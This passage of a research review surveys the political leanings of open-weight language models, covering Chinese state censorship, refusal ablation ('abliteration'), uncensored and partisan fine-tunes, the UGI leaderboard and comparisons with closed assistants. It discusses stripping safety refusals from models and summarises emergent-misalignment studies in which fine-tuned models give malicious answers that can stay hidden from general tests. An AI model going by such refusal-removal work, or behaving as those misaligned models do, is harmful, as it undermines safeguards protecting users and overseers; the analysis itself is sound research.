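ChatGPT's answer in Simplified characters described the Uyghurs' language and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. Its answer in Traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide. Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but its strength varies. They trained a classifier to recognise text from censored sources, and with Chinese prompts it flagged significantly more of the Simplified answers than the Traditional ones for only four of the models. They also counted any difference in refusals as possible evidence, even when a model refused more often in Traditional characters.

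In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages that matched news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

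To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further pretrained the open-weight Llama 2 13B on different sets of Chinese documents, then gave it standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text, including unscripted news on the same subjects from the same dates, had a similar but weaker effect. This is good evidence that state-scripted text can shift a model's position through pretraining, although this one older model had little Chinese in its original training data and may be easier to influence than most.

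Removing refusals wouldn't change a position acquired in this way, because the model isn't refusing anything. Ko's results for Nemotron look like an example. The source model agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Across all the Taiwan statements, the gap between the scripts was 0.53 before abliteration and 0.51 after it. Statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed almost no gap, so the model wasn't simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

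Ko also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents. Of those that mentioned Taiwan, 14.5% of the Simplified ones used Beijing's terms, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Absorbing such text is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the gap. In post-training, NVIDIA also used data generated by Chinese models, which could have had the same effect.

### How far this carries to left and right

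The evidence on Chinese political topics gives some reason to expect that an abliterated Llama would keep most of its left lean. That lean, like the official Chinese positions, seems to come partly from pretraining text and partly from post-training examples.

But an official script differs from an ordinary political lean. R1's stock answers are narrow, and they often disappear if the model reasons first. They also conceal facts that the model can state under other conditions. A model's support for a higher minimum wage conceals no such fact. If the model opposes the minimum wage after an edit, it hasn't become more truthful, and researchers would have no historical record to check whether the edit revealed an existing opinion or created a new one.

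The two model families in Ko's test suggest different outcomes for Western models. Qwen's refusals and official formulas may have come from the same training, which would explain why an edit aimed at the refusals weakened both. The closest Western equivalent is probably the stock reply that an AI has no political views, which abliteration could remove while leaving the model's lean in place. Nemotron rarely refused questions about Taiwan, and its position barely changed after abliteration. Most Western models likewise rarely refuse questions about taxes or welfare, so Nemotron is probably the better guide for those subjects. Its results suggest that an abliterated model would keep its source's lean while agreeing somewhat more often with statements from both left and right.

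The hub may also offer a wider range of positions on Chinese topics than the large Western assistants do. In Frank's screen, those assistants treated Chinese and Western topics about equally, whereas some uncensored descendants of Chinese models probably still give Beijing's account of Taiwan or 1989. An English-language questionnaire about taxes and abortion would not detect this variety.

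## Fine-tuning on new data: uncensored and partisan models

Refusal ablation does not train a model on new data, so any change in its opinions is a side effect. Fine-tuning can change opinions that ablation would not, whether the goal is to remove refusals or to install a viewpoint. R1-1776 was fine-tuned partly for each purpose.

### Uncensored fine-tunes and their source models

Makers' claims about uncensored models, like Hartford's for Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, are mostly about compliance. The AI company Venice announced its edition of Dolphin as "the most uncensored AI model yet", in a post that 10a Labs cites. Neither claim addresses the model's position on issues such as abortion or taxes. No published study seems to compare Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, Dolphin or Nous Hermes with its source model on a standard test of stances, although a community leaderboard lists political test results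 for many hub models.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs*, by Rozado, included one community fine-tune, OpenHermes 2.5, among its 24 chat models. OpenHermes failed to give a usable answer less than 1% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4. The 24 models averaged left of center on the Political Compass Test (−3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, with standard deviations of about 1.7), so OpenHermes probably leaned left too, although it could be an exception. Rozado didn't test the pretrained Mistral model behind it, so the study can't show what the fine-tuning changed.

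The closest comparisons of community versions with their source models measure toxic language. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave 2,400 prompts to small Llama, Gemma and Phi models and to popular derivatives of them. A classifier marked a reply as toxic if it looked like abuse of a racial, religious or other group. An uncensored Llama 2 7B gave toxic replies to 10.0% of the prompts, compared with 6.3% for Meta's chat version. An abliterated Gemma 2 2B gave toxic replies to 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for its source, a difference of about five replies.

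One model of each kind, from different families, is too little evidence to conclude that new training data changes a model more than a weight edit does. The largest increase, from 3.5% to 10.0%, was in a derivative of Phi-3 mini that was not labeled uncensored.

The uncensored Llama's extra toxicity seems to come mostly from a greater tendency to continue in a prompt's abusive tone. It gave about 89 more toxic replies than Meta's version, and about 81 of those came from 1,000 prompts that were already severely toxic. On the 400 prompts about race, gender, age and religion, it gave 40 toxic replies and Meta's version gave 44, so the increase doesn't look like a change of attitude towards particular groups.

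Toxicity also rose when nobody was trying to uncensor anything. Hawkins and colleagues retrained the instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The percentages of toxic replies were:

| Model | Pretrained base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
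| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Hawkins and colleagues offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may undo some of the models' original post-training, in which case they should return to the level of their pretrained bases. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 nearly did, but Gemma 2B rose well above its base and Llama 2 didn't rise at all. Or the models may learn patterns from the new data, in which case they should end up at similar rates. Their rates did end up closer together than they started, but those of the pretrained bases were fairly close together too, so four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

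Instruction-tuned models usually score further left than their pretrained bases, so fine-tuning that made a model forget its post-training would shift its scores back towards the centre, whatever the fine-tuning examples were about. It would be easy to mistake this shift for the return of an opinion that post-training had suppressed.

### Political scores after training on neutral text

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning on non-political data affects political scores. They fine-tuned small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 on four pairs of datasets. Each pair had one political and one non-political dataset for the same task. For example, a model learned to answer either mathematical or political questions, or to summarise either scientific papers or political news. The models then took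 the Political Compass Test with ten prompts and several generation settings, which produced 2,693 usable results.

Neutral data moved the scores significantly in about four fifths of cases, and political data in about three quarters. Some of the shifts on the economic axis, in points, were:

| Model and task | Shift after neutral data | Shift after political data |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, summaries | 4.28 | 2.36 |
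| Llama, questions and answers | 3.20 | 0.40 |
| Llama, classification | 0.45 | 2.43 |
| Gemma, classification | 0.01 | 1.49 |

Where a model's scores end up depends on the data used to fine-tune it, though perhaps on their length or style as much as their politics. In Kamal and colleagues' results, the neutral and political versions of the same model differed significantly on the social axis in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They conclude that the political content of the training data makes no difference, but their results support this only for how often the scores move.

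Maths problems presumably teach a model nothing about trade unions or the death penalty, so training on them more likely changes how it handles the test, for instance by making it more inclined to agree with any statement. Forgetting can't explain all the changes, because two of the neutral datasets moved Llama one way on the social axis and the other two moved it the opposite way.

This makes a before-and-after test of an uncensored fine-tune hard to interpret. If Llama 3 8B moves three points on the economic axis after training on refusal-free examples, the missing refusals may not be the cause, since training on maths moved it just as far. A fairer test would be to train a second copy on the same data with the refusals left in and compare the two fine-tunes.

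### Models trained to take a side

Rozado built three early partisan models by fine-tuning GPT-3.5. LeftWingGPT was trained on text from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and RightWingGPT on text from *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. DepolarizingGPT was trained on material from a think tank that tries to combine ideas from both sides. The training data for all three also included answers that GPT-3.5 had generated for this purpose. On political tests, RightWingGPT scored on the right, LeftWingGPT on the left, and DepolarizingGPT closer to the centre.

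*PoliTune*, by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, did something similar with the open-weight Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It used posts from Truth Social, whose audience is mostly conservative, for the right-leaning versions and posts from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for the left-leaning ones. A larger Llama model picked out relevant posts and wrote opposing pairs of answers on the same subjects. The trained models moved towards the intended side of the Political Compass. GPT-4 also rated the right-trained Llama's answers close to 20 on a scale from 0 (left) to 20 (right).

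That rating is based on only five prompts, three of them about the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. A model can learn which politicians to praise without learning consistent views on policy. When Agiza and colleagues asked a Mistral model trained on left-leaning data about its ideology, it called itself a libertarian.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos tried to draw finer political distinctions in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, a 2025 conference paper. They trained versions of Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 to represent five American positions: progressive-left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative-right. Much of the training text came from politicians, whom they placed on this scale by the bills each had sponsored or co-sponsored in Congress.

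On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the fine-tuned progressive-left models scored 7.38 points to the left of the centrist ones. When the researchers only told the original models which ideology to adopt, the gap was 2.44. The two left-wing positions were about 1.0 point apart and the two right-wing ones about 1.9. Neither gap was statistically significant, so the five labels gave roughly three distinguishable positions.

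The models also decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), Llama's progressive-left version scored 0.263 and its left-wing version 0.277, so the more radical label made almost no difference. Each prompt named the sponsor's party, so the models could have based their decisions on party alone.

Fine-tuning can move open-weight models far to the left or right, yet Faulborn and colleagues found none clearly on the right in their sample. Their result leaves unclear how many right-leaning models the hub contains. Paschalides and colleagues say they released theirs, so at least a few are public. Agiza and colleagues published code and data that anyone could use to build their models, whereas Rozado offered the GPT-3.5 versions only through a website. Hobbyists may well have published others, including religious ones, but a label on a model's page doesn't show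 how the model answers.

A model's questionnaire score may not carry over to its writing either. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained models on the letters of survey answers and found no discernible difference in their free-form replies. Most of these partisan models learned from full written arguments, so they should be less prone to this problem.

### When training on one subject changes opinions on others

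*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to lean left or right on one political topic also made them lean the same way on unrelated topics.

The training data need not be political at all. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, researchers fine-tuned the closed model GPT-4.1 on answers about economics or musical taste. The right-coded music answers favoured country music, and the left-coded ones favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. None of them mentioned a party, a politician or a policy. The resulting positions on the Political Compass were:

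| Training data | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Left-coded music | −9.63 | −8.82 |
| Right-coded music | +3.38 | +6.10 |

On a German voting-advice test, the model with musical preferences associated with the political right gave answers closest to those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament.

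Fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly further right than fine-tuning on right-leaning ones did. Balanced answers may be to the right of a model that starts so far left, or some of the movement may come from fine-tuning itself, as in Kamal and colleagues' experiments. Comparing the left and right versions with each other removes the effect of fine-tuning itself, because both versions answered the same questions. They differ on the economic axis by 6 points for economics and 13 for music, so the slant of the data matters.

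The open-weight Gemma 3 12B is a better guide to hub models, and its free writing changed much less. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), fine-tuning on right-coded music moved its average score by −0.04, and fine-tuning on left-coded music moved it by +0.02, although the right-coded version moved left on criminal justice. But when the model had to choose between two answers, its share of left-coded choices fell from 39% to 12% after right-coded training and rose to 54% after left-coded training. A forced-choice survey of the hub could therefore find large differences between fine-tunes whose free writing is similar.

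Ordinary fine-tuning could shift a model's politics by accident. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on workplace advice that treated individual complaints as systemic problems moved it left almost as far as fine-tuning it on left-leaning economics answers did. Most developers combine several kinds of data, which may weaken the effect. Mixing the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift and almost eliminated the rightward one. If that pattern holds more widely, accidental leftward shifts will survive mixing more often than rightward ones.

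The direction of the political shift isn't always predictable. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B only on the names of favourite sports teams. One version favoured teams from the American South and the other teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both changed in similar ways, with no clear lean. For example, both supported gun rights more than the source model did.

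Some of these new opinions did not reflect a consistent view. The source model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while the fine-tuned versions occasionally gave a 1. When asked to explain a 1, the southern version once replied that "Marriage equality is a basic human right". Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, or that they may have learned from the blunt answers in the training data to express opinions at all. The second possibility also applies to uncensored fine-tunes, because their makers remove disclaimers from the training data too.

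Researchers call a more extreme version of this spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, the effect mostly disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to learn from the intent the examples imply as well as their content. The same paper traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept the activations out of those directions during training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero.

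An uncensored fine-tune might therefore learn more than compliance. Examples in which an assistant cheerfully helps with anything could imply a speaker who doesn't care about harm, and the model might then answer moral questions as that speaker would. Examples written as frank advice between adults might have no such effect. This is an inference from experiments on other data, but it is a reason to expect two uncensored fine-tunes of the same model to give different moral answers even if both have stopped refusing.

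A standard questionnaire could miss such a change. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), earlier experiments found that mixing in other data, or training on harmless data afterwards, can hide emergent misalignment from general tests even though it still appears on prompts that resemble the training that caused it. An uncensored model trained mainly on role-play might answer a political questionnaire exactly as its source model does but express quite different views in a story.

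## The community leaderboard that gives hub models a political test

The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard on Hugging Face gives the same political test to source models, fine-tunes, merges, abliterated models and closed assistants. It is the closest thing to a census of the political leanings of models on the hub. The main score measures how much sensitive or controversial information a model can and will provide, and the political results don't affect it. A volunteer who goes by DontPlanToEnd runs the leaderboard and was still updating it in 2026.

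Nobody appears to have published the average or spread of political scores for each kind of model on the leaderboard, so it can't yet show whether altered models vary more politically than closed assistants. Its results table would, however, allow several useful comparisons.

### How the test works

In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, DontPlanToEnd first proposed the Political Compass Test because it is the best-known test and its two axes make a simple chart. After a user objected that two axes would miss more complex ideologies, DontPlanToEnd leaned towards 12axes, a quiz with twelve scales. The finished leaderboard reports twelve scales, each as a percentage between two opposing traits. It also reports four broader scores (government, diplomacy, economy and society) and a combined figure called Political Lean.

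A combined score needs a rule for which scales count as left or right. For a similar nine-scale quiz, one user suggested building the left–right score from the scales on tradition, religion, markets, multiculturalism and globalism, and a separate libertarian–authoritarian score from the other four. Under any rule like this, a model that favors both economic equality and traditional religion can get the same combined score as one with moderate views on both. The separate scales are therefore better for measuring how varied a group of models is.

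The leaderboard also lists 38 ideologies, from Anarcho-Communism to Anarcho-Capitalism, each with a fixed position on the four broader scores. Centrism is at 50 on all four. Liberalism is at 60 for diplomacy and society, 40 for government and 50 for the economy. If each model gets the nearest label, a model with 54 for diplomacy and society, 46 for government and 50 for the economy is labelled Centrism. Moving the first three scores by two points, to 56, 56 and 44, changes the label to Liberalism. A model that answers at random should also get the Centrism label, because it should score near 50 on all four, provided the statements are balanced.

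DontPlanToEnd's draft prompt told the model that it was filling out a quiz and had to reply with only one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Short replies suit an automated test because a program can read them without a judge. The GPT and Claude models that DontPlanToEnd tried didn't refuse. DontPlanToEnd wanted to leave out a "neutral/unsure" option because some models might use it to avoid taking the test. The final prompt may differ from this draft.

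Like other forced-choice tests, a political test without a neutral option assigns a definite position even to a model with no steady view. A user called AphidHf proposed multiple-choice knowledge questions for the leaderboard in which one option is always a refusal, and a similar format might work better here. A political test could offer both "neutral" and "decline to answer" so that researchers could count them separately.

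Another user wanted models to take the test while playing a role, such as Hitler, to see how far they would move from their usual answers. DontPlanToEnd preferred to measure each model's own general outlook. The leaderboard's political scores therefore describe a model's default stances, not the range of positions it will argue on request.

The leaderboard runs downloadable models as compressed copies. DontPlanToEnd had used 4-bit copies and planned to switch to 8-bit, but settled on 6-bit. A user in the thread posted scores that supported this compromise. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3 8B scored 65.23 at 8 bits, 65.06 at 6 bits and 64.64 at 4 bits. These scores measure only knowledge, and compression could affect political answers differently.

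### Results that makers have reported

Makers use the political results to advertise their models. SicariusSicariiStuff, for example, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B mostly on text from books, with some Wikipedia material on controversial topics to reduce refusals. The model card for the resulting *Negative_LLAMA_70B* (2025) lists a "neutral centrist political view" next to its January 2025 leaderboard score. The card doesn't include Llama 3.3's political result, so readers can't tell from it whether the fine-tuning moved the model towards the centre.

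SicariusSicariiStuff compared an abliterated model with its source in *Impish_LLAMA_4B Abliterated* and reported that abliteration changed the model's political ideology on the leaderboard. This was surprising because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs was extremely low.

Answers can still change when the divergence is low. Suppose the source model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, and the edit reverses these figures. The divergence on that statement is only about 0.0008, but a test that records the most likely answer will show a switch from "agree" to "disagree". A few such switches could change the ideology label. One pair of models is also too few to show whether abliteration generally moves models in a particular direction.

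SicariusSicariiStuff adds that left-leaning models are usually smarter than others, probably because they match the training data of the leading companies' models more closely. Random answering could explain part of this pattern, since it pulls a weak model's score towards the centre.

Users' comments suggest that the highest-ranked models mostly leaned left when the test was new. In *The new leader is fantastic!*, a thread about the redesigned leaderboard, one user congratulated SicariusSicariiStuff on having "the only top model skewed slightly positive". If positive scores mean right of centre, the other top models scored left of centre or at zero.

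### The argument about error margins

AphidHf's main criticism was that the leaderboard gave scores without any measure of uncertainty. The example was its willingness score, which ran from 0 to 10 and measured how readily a model complied. From the rounded values, AphidHf worked out that it depended on only 11 questions, and recommended showing a Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion. If a model complies with a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ questions, the interval is

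$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A model that complied with all 11 questions would score 10, with an interval from 7.4 to 10. One that complied with 10 of them would score 9.1, with an interval from 6.2 to 9.8. The two scores are too close to show that the first model is really more willing.

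DontPlanToEnd replied that it wasn't clear what to take a standard deviation of, because the questions were not a random sample, every model got the same ones, and the settings were nearly deterministic, so a model usually gave the same answers each time. AphidHf then asked how likely a model with a 9.1 would be to get a 10 if someone wrote new questions on the same topics or reworded the old ones.

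DontPlanToEnd is right that repeating a deterministic test adds no information and that using the same questions makes comparisons between models fairer. But AphidHf's objection matters more for the political test, because people want to know a model's outlook, not just its answers to one quiz. If ten equally weighted statements decide a scale and "agree" counts half as much as "strongly agree", a different wording could easily change one answer from "agree" to "disagree" and move the model by five percentage points.

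In Faulborn and colleagues' study, changing the prompt moved one base model from left to right. The leaderboard seems to use one wording of each statement and one prompt, and it publishes no error margins for its political scores. Running the test with several random seeds, as AphidHf suggested, would show where a model was nearly split between answers. Testing whether a model expresses a consistent view would require rewording and reversing the statements.

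AphidHf also criticized the intelligence score the leaderboard used at the time. The score was based on the questions whose results correlated most with model size, so it favored large models by design. DontPlanToEnd agreed that the existing questions were a poor basis for the score and planned a separate set that would give models no reason to refuse.

### Which models get tested

Users ask DontPlanToEnd to evaluate particular models, so the leaderboard isn't a random sample of the hub. One request in 2026 was for the third version of an "obliterated" Gemma 4 E4B. People who want models without refusals are presumably more likely to make such requests than people who want a model with conservative or socialist views. A partisan fine-tune could therefore be missing from the leaderboard because nobody asked for it.

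Some makers also compete for rank. In *Someone should Heretic/Abliterate zai-org/GLM-5*, a user urged others to abliterate Zhipu's GLM-5 because the result might reach first place. Since the political test doesn't count towards the rank, makers have little reason to train for it. But competition encourages many attempts at the same edit. When another user listed five GLM-5 variants, the first user replied that most of them were copies of one variant.

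Popular source models have even more variants. Abliterlitics, a project that compares abliterated models, selected 23 versions of Gemma 4 E4B alone, based on popularity and recency. Fine-tunes can also have many derivatives. According to *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), another of SicariusSicariiStuff's model cards, people used Negative_LLAMA_70B in more than 400 merges, about 300 of which are still on the hub. If those merges kept some of its political lean, a count of models would include the effects of one maker's choice of training data hundreds of times.

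### Comparisons the table would allow

*UGI Leaderboard*, a third-party viewer of the leaderboard's data, can sort models into foundation models, fine-tunes and merges. It treats models with no known parameter count as proprietary. A researcher could calculate the mean and standard deviation of the political scores for each class, and compare their ranges using samples of equal size. Differences between the classes might still come from the models' ancestry. For example, if most of the merges descend from Llama and most of the fine-tunes from Mistral, the comparison is partly between Meta's models and Mistral AI's.

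Matching each derivative with its source avoids much of this problem. If $s_i$ is the score of derivative $i$, the quantity to study is

$$\Delta_i = s_i - s_{\text{source}(i)}$$

The viewer has no separate class for abliterated models, so a researcher would have to find them by name and look up their source models. Differences near zero between the abliterated models and their sources would support Weidmann's view that abliteration doesn't change opinions, a consistent shift to the right would support Hartford's, and a scatter in both directions would suggest random damage.

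The near-copies would help to estimate measurement error. If two almost identical versions of GLM-5 differ by four points, a four-point difference between a source model and its abliterated version is only weak evidence that abliteration had an effect. Comparing several independent abliterations of the same source would also help to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of one maker's mistakes.

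Dated copies of the table could provide another check. DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard* has a public file history, and one copy of that history lists 675 changes. If the history includes results from before and after a retest, a researcher could see how much the scores of unchanged models moved.

### Counting models and counting use

A count of models shows what is available on the hub, but many of them have hardly any users. The weights a researcher gives to the models can change the apparent spread a great deal. With weights $w_i$, the mean and standard deviation are

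$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

Imagine a hub with 100 models from four families, where every member of a family has the same score (negative for left, positive for right):

| Family | Score | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | 80 | 5,000,000 |
| B | −10 | 10 | 14,000,000 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
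| D | +40 | 5 | 10,000 |

If every model counts equally, the standard deviation is 16.8 and the mean is −23, because family A dominates. If every family counts equally, the standard deviation rises to 25.5 and the mean is 0. Weighting models by downloads reduces the standard deviation to 9.3 and puts the mean at −14.5, since almost nobody downloads the right-leaning models. The range is 70 points in all three cases.

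Giving each model family equal weight is suited to measuring how many separate outlooks the hub offers, because copies don't count as new opinions. But it can also hide differences within a family. If one person trains Llama to be strongly conservative and another trains it to be strongly progressive, the family average might not change. A researcher should therefore report the spread within families as well as between them. Merged models are harder to group because they can have several parents, but grouping them by their shared pretrained base would usually work.

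Downloads are a better guide to what people use, and a tiny share of Hugging Face repositories accounts for nearly all downloads. A re-upload of Negative_LLAMA_70B had 17 downloads in a month, and a re-upload of Assistant_Pepe_70B had eight. Weighting by downloads gives such copies almost no influence, and would probably also reduce the influence of any rarely used partisan models. The hub could therefore host models with a wide range of opinions while most users download models with a narrow range.

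Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. One download can supply a website with thousands of users, and a script can download the same model repeatedly without anyone talking to it. Lifetime totals favor older models. Compressed copies often have their own pages, so their downloads need to be added to the original model's. Closed assistants have no downloads, so comparing their use with that of hub models would require counts of conversations or users for both.

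## Political positions of open-weight and closed assistants

Whether altered models widen the range of opinion depends on how much closed assistants already differ from one another and from open-weight models on release. Several studies have tested both kinds of model as their developers released them. Most models in both groups lean left, and much of the variety among closed assistants comes from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

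### Openness is a weak predictor

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put American survey questions to 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. Thirty were open-weight and 13 were closed. On divisive topics such as abortion, immigration and the presidential election, the researchers sorted the answers into pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral. A model's score combines the balance of its answers with their consistency:

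$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{Dem}} - N_{\text{Rep}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 3}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the three kinds of answer. It is zero if the model always gives the same kind and $\log_2 3$ if it gives all three equally often. The score runs from −1 (Republican) to 1 (Democratic). A score near zero can mean inconsistency as well as moderation. For example, a model with 60% Democratic, 10% Republican and 30% neutral answers has a balance of 0.5 but a score of only 0.09.

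Of the 41 models with usable answers, 10 scored above 0.4 ("left-leaning"), 19 between 0 and 0.4 ("center-left") and 12 between −0.4 and 0 ("center-right"). None scored further right. The two groups looked similar:

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 22% | 27% |
| Center-left | 43% | 45% |
| Center-right | 35% | 27% |

Openness did not significantly predict a model's category, and neither did size among the open-weight models. However, the openness test could detect only a very large difference because the sample was small. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 23 open-weight models and 11 closed ones, in which each closed model accounts for nine percentage points.

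The closed models also answered only 45% of the questions on average, compared with 76% for the open-weight models, so the closed models' scores are based on fewer answers. When a model gave no valid answer to the normal prompt, Peng and colleagues used its answer to a jailbreak prompt if it gave one.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models available in late 2025, half of them labelled closed and half open. Each model took the Political Compass Test and two similar quizzes ten times. On the compass, 25 of the 26 fell in the left-libertarian quarter. The models' published scores give these figures for the two groups:

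| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Economic axis, mean | −4.09 | −3.30 |
| Economic axis, standard deviation | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| Economic axis, range | −6.54 to −0.44 | −4.19 to −1.42 |
| Social axis, mean | −5.28 | −3.36 |
| Social axis, standard deviation | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Social axis, range | −7.79 to −3.28 | −4.94 to 0.58 |

On average, the closed models were further left than the open-weight models. They were also more spread out on economics and less spread out on social questions, but each difference in spread depends heavily on one model. Removing Grok 4 lowers the closed group's standard deviation on the economic axis to 1.36, and removing Cohere's Command R lowers the open group's standard deviation on the social axis to 0.89. Command R was one of the least consistent models across the ten runs, so its position is uncertain.

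Sakhawat and colleagues rely most on SapplyValues, another of the quizzes, which scores cultural progressivism separately from attitudes to authority. The closed models averaged 4.54 for progressivism and the open-weight models 2.58, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. That calculation treats repeated runs of the same model as independent observations. Counting each model once gives averages of 4.37 and 2.94 and a p-value of about 0.01. This second p-value is probably still too small, because seven of the 13 closed models come from OpenAI and are likely to resemble one another.

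Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that closed models are more progressive because they get more safety training. Comparing models from the same developer gives mixed support for this explanation. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 4.38 for progressivism, almost the same as the 4.42 average of OpenAI's seven closed models. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B scored 2.13, well below its closed Gemini models, which scored 3.41 and 7.41.

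Other results also place open-weight models at both ends of the range, so whether a model is open-weight does little to predict its political position. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) scored six models on the Political Compass statements from −2 (left) to 2 (right). The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash were furthest left, at −1.23. Llama 4 Maverick, also open-weight, was nearest the centre, at −0.42. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored between −1.10 and −1.18.

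### Size and language

Closed assistants tend to be larger than the models people run at home, which could explain some of the difference in their political leanings. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families, using 14 languages and 11 wordings of the prompt. In all three families, the larger models gave more left-libertarian answers. The 8-billion-parameter Aya model's positions were scattered around the centre, depending on the language, while nearly all of the 32-billion-parameter model's positions fell in a tight left-libertarian cluster.

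*Large Means Left* (2025) likewise found that the lean grew with model size and varied with language, but it found no significant effect of a model's country of origin. Peng and colleagues found no size effect, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the paper's result. They compared models across many families, where differences in training could hide an effect that is visible between two sizes of the same model.

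Small models may score closer to the centre because they answer less consistently, as pretrained bases do. Sakhawat and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. GPT-5 nano scored −3.41 on economics and GPT-5 scored −5.39, and the nano version's position varied more than twice as much between runs. GPT-4.1 and its nano version show the same pattern, with a smaller gap. But Llama 3 8B varied more than twice as much as the 70B version even though the two were only 0.13 points apart on economics, so inconsistency can't be the whole explanation.

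Language can change which political quadrant a model falls in. In Turkish, the smaller Aya model was firmly on the authoritarian right, while the larger one was nearer the centre but still outside the left-libertarian cluster. Answers in Slovenian, Polish and Persian also departed from the general pattern, and English answers were among the furthest left.

Gurgurov and colleagues compared all 91 language pairs for each model. The smaller Aya model's social scores differed significantly in 28 pairs and the larger one's in 53. The larger model's positions were closer together across languages, but its answers were also steadier, which makes small differences easier to detect.

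Many derivatives on the hub are small enough for consumer hardware, so they could score closer to the centre than GPT or Gemini because of their size, even if no one had changed their political positions. A fair comparison between the hub and the closed assistants would match models by size and ask the questions in the same language.

### How far Grok widens the closed group

In *PoliticsBench* (2026), Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as a union drive and police cameras. Each scenario has four stages, with growing pressure to take a side, followed by a reflection out of character. Three judge models rated the replies on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative. The weighted total runs from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

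| Model | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.6 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek | 37.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT | 29.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen, newer version | 26.1 | 17.0 |
| Qwen, older version | 25.7 | 8.2 |
| Claude | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Grok | −7.8 | 30.8 |

The paper gives three scores for Grok. The overall mean is −7.8, which is consistent with the reported p-value of 0.27, given a standard deviation of 30.8 over 20 scenarios. A breakdown by trait gives −17.8, the weighted sum of Grok's average trait scores, and seems to cover a different mix of stages. The text also gives −22.7, which matches neither table. It places the other seven models between 19 and 39, although their lowest mean is 24.8.

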